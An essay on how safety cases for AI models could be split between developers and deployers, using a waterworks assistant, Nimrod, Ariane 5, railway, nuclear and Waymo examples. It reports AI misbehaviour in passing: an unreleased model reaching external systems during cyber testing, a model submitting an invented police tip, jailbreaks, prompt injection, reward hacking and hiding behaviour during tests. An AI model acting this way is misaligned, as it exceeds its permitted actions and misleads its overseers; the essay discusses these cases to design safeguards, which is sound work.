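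The Nimrod safety case was nearly useless. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from the duct and from the modification for air-to-air refuelling, and so prevented the loss of XV230.

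Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the review considered design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 crucial to the loss of XV230. About 20 years of the flying record came from before the last of these flaws was introduced, so the record held less than 30 years of evidence about the aircraft that took off that day.

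The way the aircraft was used had also changed. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for the oil industry, lists heavy use in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, an ageing aircraft whose retirement date kept moving, and a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had raised no alarm. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, adds that between 1998 and 2006 nobody monitored the trend in leaks or analysed past failures of the duct. People relied on the record of successful flights instead of the analysis that might have shown how much they could trust it.

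A developer could easily make the same mistake with the waterworks by citing a billion chat conversations without a known disaster. None of those conversations involved live instruments or an operator who would change a chlorine dose because of the answer.

Still, Nimrod does not clearly support separate arguments. Its safety case covered only one type of aircraft in one air force, and it failed because the people writing it didn't do the analysis. Narrowing the scope of a safety case makes the analysis possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

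### Training runs as a setting of their own

A model can do damage before it has any users. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. On the system-safety view, this is unsurprising, because even without customers the model had access to computers that could reach other people's systems.

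*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

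The documentation would cover three layers, as Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports in Chinese:

- **Alignment training:** reviewing the training data and the graders, and using agents to find and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating.
- **Containment:** hardening the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and the research systems that host it.
- **Monitoring:** catching known kinds of misbehaviour, and pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

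Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

Under these rules, training has its own hazards, safeguards and people in charge. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly divided the subject into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

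Feakins and colleagues had objected to this kind of division six months before the guidelines appeared. They criticized a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a "pretraining safety case" as one of several separate components. Feakins and colleagues argue that the stages of development are interrelated, and that a safety case is valuable because it looks at the whole system from the start of development to retirement. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests.

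The wrong chlorine figure illustrates their worry. Suppose that during training, a grader scores an answer with a number in it slightly higher than "I have no reading". The team documenting the training run sees little danger, because no real water supply depends on answers given in a sandbox. Two years later, the utility's engineers see an assistant that makes up readings and don't know why. Each document could accurately describe its own stage even though the fault spans both stages.

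OpenAI's guidelines partly address this. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, developers should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. That would help to find other models inside the company that a bad grader had affected, but it wouldn't by itself give the utility any information.

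Feakins and colleagues want each safety case to be specific to one context and to cover the system from design to retirement. For the waterworks, that means one argument running from the training data to the chlorine pump. It's hard to see who could write it, because the developer doesn't know how tired the operators get and the utility can't inspect the training. Buhl and colleagues give the job to the frontier developer and explicitly exclude companies that build products on its models.

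Feakins and colleagues don't quite follow their own advice either. The top claim in their worked example, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", mentions no particular deployment. Under that claim, they group the controls on each hazard by whether they apply during development, during deployment or afterwards. This usefully shows how to follow a hazard through a system's life, but not how their argument would change between a chat window and a control room.

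### Too many uses, too much paper

A utility that wants a general-purpose model's help in its control room can assess that use alone, without assessing the model for poetry or tax advice. This responds to the obvious objection to separate arguments, that such a model has too many uses to list. Khlaaf agrees that nobody can assess a model for every conceivable task, and sees this as a reason not to start there. In Khlaaf's view, presuming that anyone must solve that problem first would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice.

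This is a convincing answer for the utility and probably for the company. It works less well for the chat assistant, which the developer sells because people can ask it anything. Khlaaf's examples of application domains run from conservation to law, and one user might ask about several of them in an afternoon. A developer could write one argument for medical questions and another for legal ones, but it would still need an argument for the questions it hadn't anticipated. It may have to treat the chat assistant as one very large context and write a fairly general argument for it.

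Cost is a more practical worry. If each of a developer's 10,000 business customers spent as much as the Nimrod team did, the total would exceed £4 billion. Supporters of separate arguments can answer that the effort should be proportional to the risk. Khlaaf's method gives each hazard an index, from 1A for catastrophic and frequent to 4E for negligible and improbable, so that assessors know which to address first. A company that uses the model to tidy up meeting minutes might need only a one-page argument. But someone competent still has to look at the use and decide that a page is enough, and a small company may not employ anyone who can.

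When safety cases take a lot of work and many are needed, people copy them. Suppose the company uses the utility's safety case as a template and changes "operator" to "employee" throughout. The new document reads as well as the old one, but "a trained operator decides on every action" has become "a trained employee decides on every action", which is false because the agent sends its emails before anyone looks at them.

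The Nimrod team did something similar with the aircraft's own past. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, in which the team dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for gaps. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believe.

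British regulators and military engineers have tried to prevent a repeat of the Nimrod safety case's failures. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors has an appendix on that case's shortcomings and traps. *MASSC Issue 3*, the military manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on such pitfalls and a checklist for the operating context. The checklist at least makes people writing a safety case record where the aircraft will fly and what it will do there, although checklists can also encourage the tick-box approach that was a problem with Nimrod.

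OpenAI's dissenting report is probably a better defence against copying, because its writer has to look for flaws and has no stake in the original text. For the company agent, the writer would need to understand the email system and have permission to delay the launch. A developer can find such people for a few training runs a year, but finding them for thousands of deployments would be much harder. The teams with the least money to spend on a safety case are also the most likely to copy someone else's.

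## The case for a shared core with parts for each context

With a shared core and local parts, the developer and each deployer argue only about what they can find out. The developer makes an argument that holds under stated assumptions. Each deployer shows that its own setting meets those assumptions, and it deals with the hazards that arise there.

Aircraft engineers faced a similar choice around 2000. Older aircraft had separate computers for separate jobs. Integrated modular avionics runs many jobs on a shared set of computers, and engineers can move a job from one computer to another. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) considered two obvious ways to show that such a system is safe. Justifying every possible arrangement of jobs would cost far too much for anything but a small system. Justifying a single arrangement would waste the flexibility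 that made shared computers attractive, because any change would need a new safety case. Kelly proposed building the safety case from modules that engineers could combine, remove and replace.

The method resembles an older one from software engineering. A "rely" condition is something that a piece of software may assume about its surroundings, and a "guarantee" is what the software does as long as the condition holds. For an AI model, let A be the developer's assumptions and G the property that the developer guarantees:

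1. If A holds, the model has property G. (The developer argues this once.)
2. A holds in this deployment. (The deployer argues this.)
3. So the model has property G in this deployment.
4. Given G and the local safeguards, the risk from this deployment's hazards is tolerable. (The deployer argues this too.)

If A is false in some deployment, the model may still have the property there, but the deployer has no argument that it does.

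### Modules and contracts

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Each claim, called a goal, has its own box, and arrows connect it to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. Other boxes contain the context and assumptions behind a claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also sets out how to split a diagram into modules.

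Suppose the developer's module contains the goal "When the model's material lacks a figure, the model reports the figure as missing at least 999 times in 1,000", which the developer marks as public so that others can cite it. The utility's module contains the goal "Operators will very rarely act on an invented chlorine reading." The utility supports this goal by citing the developer's as an "away goal", meaning a claim whose support is in another module. According to SCSC, anyone who cites an away goal also asserts that the context behind it is consistent with their own.

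The utility can't honestly assert that unless it can see the context. Each module therefore has an interface listing the claims it supports, the claims that must be supported elsewhere, and the assumptions that affect either. Kelly wants the list to include even assumptions deep inside the argument, because any of them might conflict with something in another module.

A contract records how the modules fit together. It can be a simple table in which the two sides list which claims support which, and which context and evidence they have found to be consistent. Here the developer's claim is about the model's replies and the utility's is about what operators do, so someone has to add a claim linking the two, for example that operators see the whole reply and not just the first line on a small screen.

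Contracts save work when something changes. If the developer retrains the model and can still support the same guarantee under the same assumptions, the utility can keep its argument. If the guarantee drops from 999 in 1,000 to 990 in 1,000, the utility knows which of its claims to recheck.

Kelly describes the consistency check as "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". Sound modules also don't guarantee a safe system, so a separate argument has to cover how the parts interact. For example, an assistant that correctly reports a missing reading and an alarm system that silences repeated messages could together leave an operator with no warning.

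### Railways, reactors and hospitals

European railways have a standard for this kind of division. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2018), which covers electronic signalling, distinguishes three kinds of safety case:

- **Generic product:** a piece of equipment that many kinds of system could use, such as a device that operates signals.
- **Generic application:** a system for a class of uses, such as an interlocking (which stops signallers setting conflicting routes) for a certain type of station.
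- **Specific application:** the interlocking at one particular station, including its data, wiring and installation.

The supplier of a generic product must make assumptions about where people will use it. Under the standard, these assumptions become "safety-related application conditions", unless the supplier can show that the user's procedures already deal with them. The specific safety case must give evidence that the station meets each condition, or that the people who run and maintain it have accepted responsibility for the condition.

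A railway can accept a generic product based on an earlier independent assessment, but CENELEC does not allow this for specific applications. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, likewise tells applicants that only a safety case for the specific application can support an acceptance, though that case may draw on generic ones.

The middle level of the railway scheme would be useful for AI. A supplier could write one case for "an assistant in a small waterworks control room", with rules for setting it up. Fifty similar waterworks could then share that case instead of needing fifty unrelated arguments, and each utility would show that it had followed the rules and that its plant fitted them.

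CENELEC's current railway standard, *Railway Application* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in May, and national standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw anything that conflicts with it. The new edition keeps the separate clauses on generic and specific safety cases, and cross-acceptance is still meant only for generic products and applications.

Britain's nuclear regulators use a similar split in Generic Design Assessment, which examines a reactor design before anyone has to commit to building it on a particular site. The reactor company defines a "generic site envelope", a set of conditions such as earthquake strength, flood levels, extreme weather and cooling-water temperature, to cover the places where the reactor might go. It then argues that the design is safe within that envelope. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation,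 which doesn't permit anyone to build. The operator still needs a site licence, has to show that the real site fits the envelope or justify the differences, and takes on the issues that the regulators left for later.

ONR confirmed its acceptance of the UK EPR design in December 2012, and that reactor is now under construction at Hinkley Point C. The regulators still use the process, and began assessing Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor in 2022. A reactor's envelope is easier to write than a language model's, because engineers can measure the warmest seawater at Hinkley and compare it with a specified limit. It is harder to say whether developers can specify operating conditions for a general-purpose model at all.

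The nearest precedent for AI is probably in English healthcare, because it concerns software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 covers how manufacturers of health IT systems manage clinical risk from design to delivery, and DCB0160 covers how the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that deploy those systems manage clinical risk in their own use of them.

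NHS guidance entitles a deploying organisation to ask for the manufacturer's safety case report. The report includes "transferred" controls, which the manufacturer leaves to the deployer. For instance, a prescribing system might be safe only if a nurse first confirms the patient's weight, and the hospital has to make sure that someone does. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, a supplier's documents must be good enough for the deployer to carry out an informed risk assessment.

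Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions (4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160) are from 2018. Health and care bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, but newer powers would let future versions require both these bodies and IT suppliers to comply. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

The review also shows that dividing the work between two organisations doesn't ensure that either of them does it. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory, but participants consistently found the ways of enforcing them insufficient and named AI governance among the critical gaps.

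### Five assumptions and three deployments

A developer might guarantee that its model will report missing figures 999 times in 1,000, subject to five assumptions. The first four in the table set out when the guarantee holds. The fifth is a condition of use, because the model will still occasionally invent a figure.

| Assumption | Consumer chat assistant | Company agent | Control-room assistant |
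|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the version that the developer tested | **Meets.** The developer installs it | **Can't check.** The developer updates the model remotely, and the company sees only a product name | **Meets.** The utility's contract fixes the version |
| The inputs resemble those in the developer's tests | **Meets.** The developer can compare its tests with real conversations | **Can't check.** The company hasn't seen the tests | **Can't check.** The utility hasn't seen the tests |
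| Missing data reaches the model marked as missing | **Can't check.** Users paste in whatever they have | **Meets.** Empty fields in the records carry a label | **Fails.** When a sensor goes silent, the software repeats its last value |
| No text from strangers reaches the model, since it may contain instructions that the model follows by mistake | **Fails.** The assistant reads web pages | **Fails.** The agent reads incoming email | **Meets.** The assistant reads only the plant's own instruments and manuals |
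| A person checks a figure before anyone acts on it | **Can't check.** Nobody knows what users do with an answer | **Fails.** The agent's emails go out unread | **Meets.** An operator decides on every action |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI applications often depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the configuration that the safety case describes.

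None of the three deployments meets all five assumptions. Each may still be safe, but its deployer has to fix the gaps or make its own safety argument to cover them. The company could hold the agent's emails until an employee approves them. The developer could test the model on hostile web pages and emails and, if the guarantee still held, drop the assumption about strangers' text for every deployer.

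The control room shows how a guarantee and local facts combine. In the earlier example, the operators asked for 73,000 figures a year and missed one error in ten. An uncaught error did harm once in 100 times, and the acceptable rate of harm was 0.001 a year. Now suppose that one request in 100 comes while the relevant sensor is silent. If the guarantee holds, the expected number of harms a year from invented readings is at most:

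73,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.00073

This is within the limit and leaves 0.00027 for every other kind of wrong figure. The developer supplied only the 1 in 1,000. The utility supplied the other numbers, which the developer could not have found by testing the model.

In this control room, though, the third assumption is false. When a sensor stops sending data, the software repeats its last value, so the model has a figure and passes it on. This doesn't break the model's guarantee, but all 730 answers given during sensor failures are now out of date. If the operators still catch nine in ten and the other odds stay the same, the expected number of harms rises to 0.73 a year, which is 730 times the limit. The utility can fix this without changing the model by making the software send "no reading" when a sensor stops sending data. It also has to confirm that the fix works, because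 requiring it in the contract doesn't ensure that the software does it.

### What the developer knows and what the deployer knows

Only the chat assistant meets the second assumption, because its developer also deploys it and so has both the test inputs and the real conversations. For the control room, the developer has the test inputs and the utility has the logs, so nobody can compare them until one side shares its data.

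The developer knows how it trained the model, which answers earned high scores, what its testers tried and which faults it has found but not fixed. It may also know what has gone wrong for other customers. It has some reason not to share this, since a list of a model's weaknesses helps attackers and discourages buyers. The utility knows that one chlorine sensor sticks in cold weather, that the night shift is often one person short, and that months ago the operators stopped reading past the first page of any answer.

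CENELEC divides the analysis at a list of hazards shared by the railway and its supplier. The railway sets a tolerable rate for each hazard. One analysis works forward from each hazard to its consequences, and another works back to its causes. The list typically also marks the boundary between the railway's responsibilities and the supplier's.

For the waterworks, the list of hazards might include "an operator sees a healthy chlorine level when the real level is unknown". The utility can estimate how long the fault would last and how many people would drink the water, while the developer can investigate why a model would invent a reading. The developer may trace the problem to the grader described in the previous section, which rewarded the model for giving numbers. With a shared list of hazards, the team documenting the training run would at least have known what to look for.

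Some facts aren't available to either side alone. For example, nobody knows how often this model misreads this plant's logs until someone tests it on them, and the contract should name who will run that test.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, is the closest version of this approach for AI. It sets out a safety case in GSN with four kinds of module. (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) At the top is an ethics argument, which covers matters such as whether the people who bear the risks also get some of the benefits. It rests on one or more system arguments, which deal with hazards, human oversight and the operating context. Each system argument rests on arguments about models, with separate modules for models built for one purpose and for general-purpose models. The pattern would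 allow the arguments for three systems to cite the same general-purpose module.

Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, but that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any context. They would not call a model with such capabilities safe or unsafe. In their view, developers should make sure, with high confidence, that the model doesn't behave in these ways, and people should assess the safety risk once they know how it will be deployed.

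One of their examples shows how a local hazard can become a requirement that engineers can test a model against. A satellite carries a neural network that detects wildfires. Because the emergency services might miss a fire, the system has to locate fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours of their starting and identify 95% of those that its instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month, since a false alarm could send firefighters to the wrong place.

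That network, however, does only one job. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt the catastrophe arguments of Clymer and colleagues, under the top claim that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". They add that whoever makes the argument must define "unacceptable outcomes", which is an improvement. But the utility needs to know how often the model invents readings, and it can't learn that from such a claim unless the developer counts an invented reading as unacceptable. The BIG argument shows where a shared core would go, but someone else has to write the guarantee.

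### European and American law

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it and tell businesses that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

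Separate duties apply to high-risk AI systems, whatever model they run on. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, make it suitably accurate and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

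The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water. The control-room assistant probably belongs on it if its failure would endanger people's health, although the utility could argue that a system which only answers questions isn't a safety component. If the utility puts a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk use, it becomes the provider under the Act and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider would then normally have to supply documentation and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

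So the Act divides the work roughly as this approach would, but it doesn't require the guarantees under stated assumptions that would connect the developer's part to the utility's. A developer can describe its model's limits only in general terms, which leaves the utility with little to check its control room against.

State laws in the US put the duties on the frontier developer as a whole. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, which both take effect at the start of 2027. None of the three laws requires a safety argument from a deployer such as a waterworks.

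SB 53 is also a law about catastrophes. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if they happen in certain ways, such as through help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control. If an operator believed a model's honest mistake and a town fell ill as a result, the incident might well seriously harm more than 50 people, but it wouldn't fit any of the categories. The state laws therefore encourage something like Anthropic's company-wide argument and leave the local parts to any other rules the deployer must follow.

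### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The system that measured its position and movement ran software from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4 had. The number grew too large and the system shut down, a fraction of a second after its backup had failed in the same way. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

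According to the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, the engineers had identified seven numbers that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4. But the code contained no reference to this reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the software's specification. The routine no longer served a purpose after lift-off.

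The engineers had shown that the unit would keep working (the guarantee) if the number stayed within range (the assumption). That assumption held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Kelly blames the accident on assumptions of this kind that nobody had made explicit where the software met its new surroundings. A contract would have put the assumption next to Ariane 5's flight path, so someone could have seen the conflict without understanding the rest of the software.

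The accident is therefore good evidence for writing assumptions down and checking them locally. It is weaker evidence that developers could do this for a language model. The Ariane engineers could work out which numbers might overflow by reading the code, but a developer can't read a model's weights in the same way. Because it doesn't know which differences matter, it may write a vague assumption such as "the inputs resemble those in our tests". A utility would find it harder to check its control room against that assumption than to check whether a value from a flight path exceeds 32,767.

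### Can an AI model's guarantees be precise enough?

In the railway, nuclear and rocket examples, engineers designed the parts to do particular things. But as Lee and colleagues put it, developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. A guarantee of 999 in 1,000 therefore summarizes test results, and a model could meet that average and still fail every time on one kind of sensor log.

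Other guarantees are even vaguer. A developer might promise that its model refuses dangerous requests, but Habli and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American AI safety institutes in which jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. The promise would hold only if nobody tried very hard to break it, and no public service can guarantee that. The utility also can't use a rating such as Anthropic's "very low" for the risk of hidden aims in its calculation.

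Still, a weak guarantee can be useful to a deployer that knows how weak it is, because the deployer can design the system to rely less on the model. Habli and colleagues describe a drone that uses an AI component to stabilise its flight. A simple monitor blocks any sudden large change in the component's commands to the propellers, so the safety argument may not have to prove as much about the component itself. The utility could similarly use ordinary software to show each sensor's status beside the assistant's answer, so that an operator would see that the chlorine sensor was not reporting, whatever the model wrote. This works only where there is something to check the answer against, which the chat assistant usually lacks.

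Guarantees can also become more precise when they start from a particular harm. In another of the York examples, an AI system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3%. The researchers added a penalty for such changes, altered the information that the system used, and retrained it, after which the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a hospital might reasonably refuse the system, but it would know how often the system recommended such changes. A developer could do something similar for a general-purpose model by asking its first few utility customers which failures worry them and testing for those.

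This wouldn't produce a precise guarantee about aims a model might be hiding. In GSN, the utility would have to mark that claim as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support. It could then limit what depends on the claim, for example by continuing to let the assistant read the instruments but not change the chlorine dose.

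## Can operating conditions be defined for a general-purpose model?

A developer that assumes "the inputs resemble those in our tests" leaves the deployer to guess which inputs are similar enough. Makers of driverless cars have a similar problem, because no test programme can cover every road in all weather. They write down the conditions they designed the car for and argue that it is safe in those conditions.

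These conditions are the car's operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic. ISO 34503, a later international standard, gives engineers a common list of attributes under three headings:

- **Scenery:** types of road, junctions, tunnels and bridges, and temporary structures such as roadworks.
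- **Environmental conditions:** rain, snow, wind, fog, dust, light and the quality of data connections.
- **Dynamic elements:** other traffic, and the speed of the car itself.

J3016 also covers what happens when a car leaves its domain. A Level 3 car alerts a human to take over. A Level 4 car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a competent human could, so its domain would have no such limits. Developers offer chat assistants on terms close to Level 5, since people may ask them almost anything.

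### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The operational design domain (ODD) that Waymo filed in California, *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (Waymo, 2026), fits on about two pages. It includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and hours, in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Most of the remaining limits come from a map of the permitted area.

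When Waymo enlarged that map, it kept the rest of the description, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved in March 2025. The same description covers two different vehicles. Waymo considers its technology "highly transferable to new environments", but still validates it again before running cars without drivers in a new area. Waymo also had to update its passenger safety plan, which the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), more than six months after Waymo had asked.

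Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes reusing for snow the validation method that the company had applied to rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, starting with a study of the different conditions that people call snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in its coldest previous city, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. So Waymo uses something like a shared core with local parts, carrying over its driving software and testing method, then testing again where the surroundings change.

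This didn't prevent a failure in April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It gave no cause and didn't describe what its tests had covered. But on the day of the incident it excluded more times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, so it evidently thought the earlier limits had been too wide. California's ODD had covered "all rain" without mentioning floods.

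Under California DMV rules, a company must test most kinds of vehicle for at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the intended domain before applying to deploy them. A car could cover that distance without encountering a flooded road.

Roadworks caused more trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. According to The Washington Times (2026), the recall report attributes this to cars failing to recognise the construction zone or prioritising the avoidance of other hazards too highly. Waymo paused its freeway rides and then resumed them, but in November three of its cars entered another closure. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV then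 barred Waymo from the state's freeways, after concluding that earlier restrictions and fixes hadn't solved the problem.

In the flood, the car detected the danger but responded badly, while in at least some of the construction zones it didn't detect the danger. A rule that the car must stop when conditions become unsuitable doesn't help if the car can't detect the change. The DMV's ban avoids this difficulty because Waymo can find every freeway on a map, whereas a construction zone may appear overnight. The ban is easy to enforce, but it also rules out a great many safe journeys.

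Even a car's domain is less definite than the lists of attributes suggest. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) calls public roads an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. It says manufacturers should keep revising the safety argument once the cars are on the road.

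### Khlaaf's categories for AI

Khlaaf, who wants a risk assessment for each use of a model, proposed extending ODDs from cars to AI systems in general. The proposal has five basic categories:

- **Application or domain:** the field of use, such as health, law or infrastructure.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people the data describes and any human who checks the system.
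- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability and other grounds of discrimination.
- **Assets:** what the organisation has to protect, including data, money, computing power and tools.

Assessors choose an application and then look for hazards in combinations of the other categories. In one of Khlaaf's examples, they combine health, training data and race and identify a hazard, a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its developers had too few pictures of darker skin.

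This is a good way to find hazards, but it leaves out much of what matters for an agent. Tools appear only among the assets. The company agent's power to delete files may need protecting, but it also needs limiting, and no category covers what the agent may do or how often. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a human in the loop, but not how long the system may run before that human checks on it. Reversibility appears only in the severity scale, and only for environmental damage. But Khlaaf encourages people to add categories, so these gaps are easy enough to fill.

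### Limits that don't depend on meaning

Engineers can measure rain in millimetres an hour, but they have no comparable unit for how unusual a question is. "Is 0.1 too low for chlorine?" might come from a student, someone with a swimming pool or an operator at a waterworks, and whether the model's answer is safe depends on facts that aren't in the question.

Operating conditions can also specify which data sources the model reads, which tools it has, what each tool may do and how often, how long the model runs between human checks, and whether someone can undo the result. Specifying these conditions doesn't require interpreting any words. Ordinary software can enforce most of them, and a staff rota can cover the human checks.

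An instruction to the model is a much weaker kind of limit. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose agent can read donors' records and send emails, but is instructed never to disclose confidential information. Even if the model obeys in 10,000 tests, the agent is still able to send the records.

Lists of forbidden actions also tend to have gaps. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in a police tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it, though a spam filter caught the tip. The instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms in general, but a list of permitted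 actions would have excluded this unless someone had added it.

Limits on quantity can cap the damage from an action even when the action is allowed. If an agent can send at most r emails an hour and an employee checks its log every T hours, then at most r × T emails can go out between checks. If the company allows 20 emails an hour to outside addresses, each with one customer's details, and someone checks every four hours, then at most 80 customers' details can leave before anyone can notice, however serious the model's mistake.

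Whether an action can be reversed depends on the same interval. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, the employee who reads the log after four hours can restore them. A ten-minute delay on outgoing emails would rarely help, because they would usually have been sent before anyone read the log.

### Three operational design domains

With invented limits, ODDs for the three deployments might look like this:

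| | Consumer chat assistant | Company agent | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General questions, but not decisions about patients or industrial plant | Office tasks that an employee has set | Explaining readings and manuals while the plant runs normally |
| Users | Anyone with a free account | About 400 employees, signed in | Eight trained operators, with two signed in at any time |
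| Data sources | The conversation and web pages | Named record systems and folders; email from known addresses | Readings less than a minute old, each with the sensor's status; current manuals |
| Tools | Web search | Record search, email and file storage | Read-only links to the instruments and manuals |
| Actions allowed | Searching and answering | Reading records, sending email, changing and deleting files | Reading and answering |
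| Action limits | 200 answers a day per account | 20 outside emails an hour, with one customer's details in each; 50 deletions a day | No commands to any equipment |
| Time between human checks | No limit; staff see only flagged conversations | Four hours | None: an operator reviews each answer before acting |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo what a user does with an answer | Deleted files last 30 days; sent emails are final | Operators can restore a dose but can't recall water already supplied |
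| On leaving the domain | Warn the user or decline to answer | Suspend the agent's access and alert an employee | Withdraw the assistant; operators use the instruments and written procedures |

The purpose is the hardest entry to enforce, since software has to classify what a conversation is about. The chat assistant's operating conditions depend mostly on this entry, because the assistant has few tools or permissions to restrict. The company can limit its agent to a fairly narrow set of actions while allowing a wide variety of requests.

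The developer can't write all three ODDs, because it doesn't decide which folders the company opens to the agent or how many operators the utility employs. It could list the kinds of input it has tested, and each deployer could then add limits on tools and actions. A single ODD covering every deployment would have to allow everything any of them needs, including deleting files and advising on chlorine, so it would rule out very little.

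### Noticing that a system has left its domain

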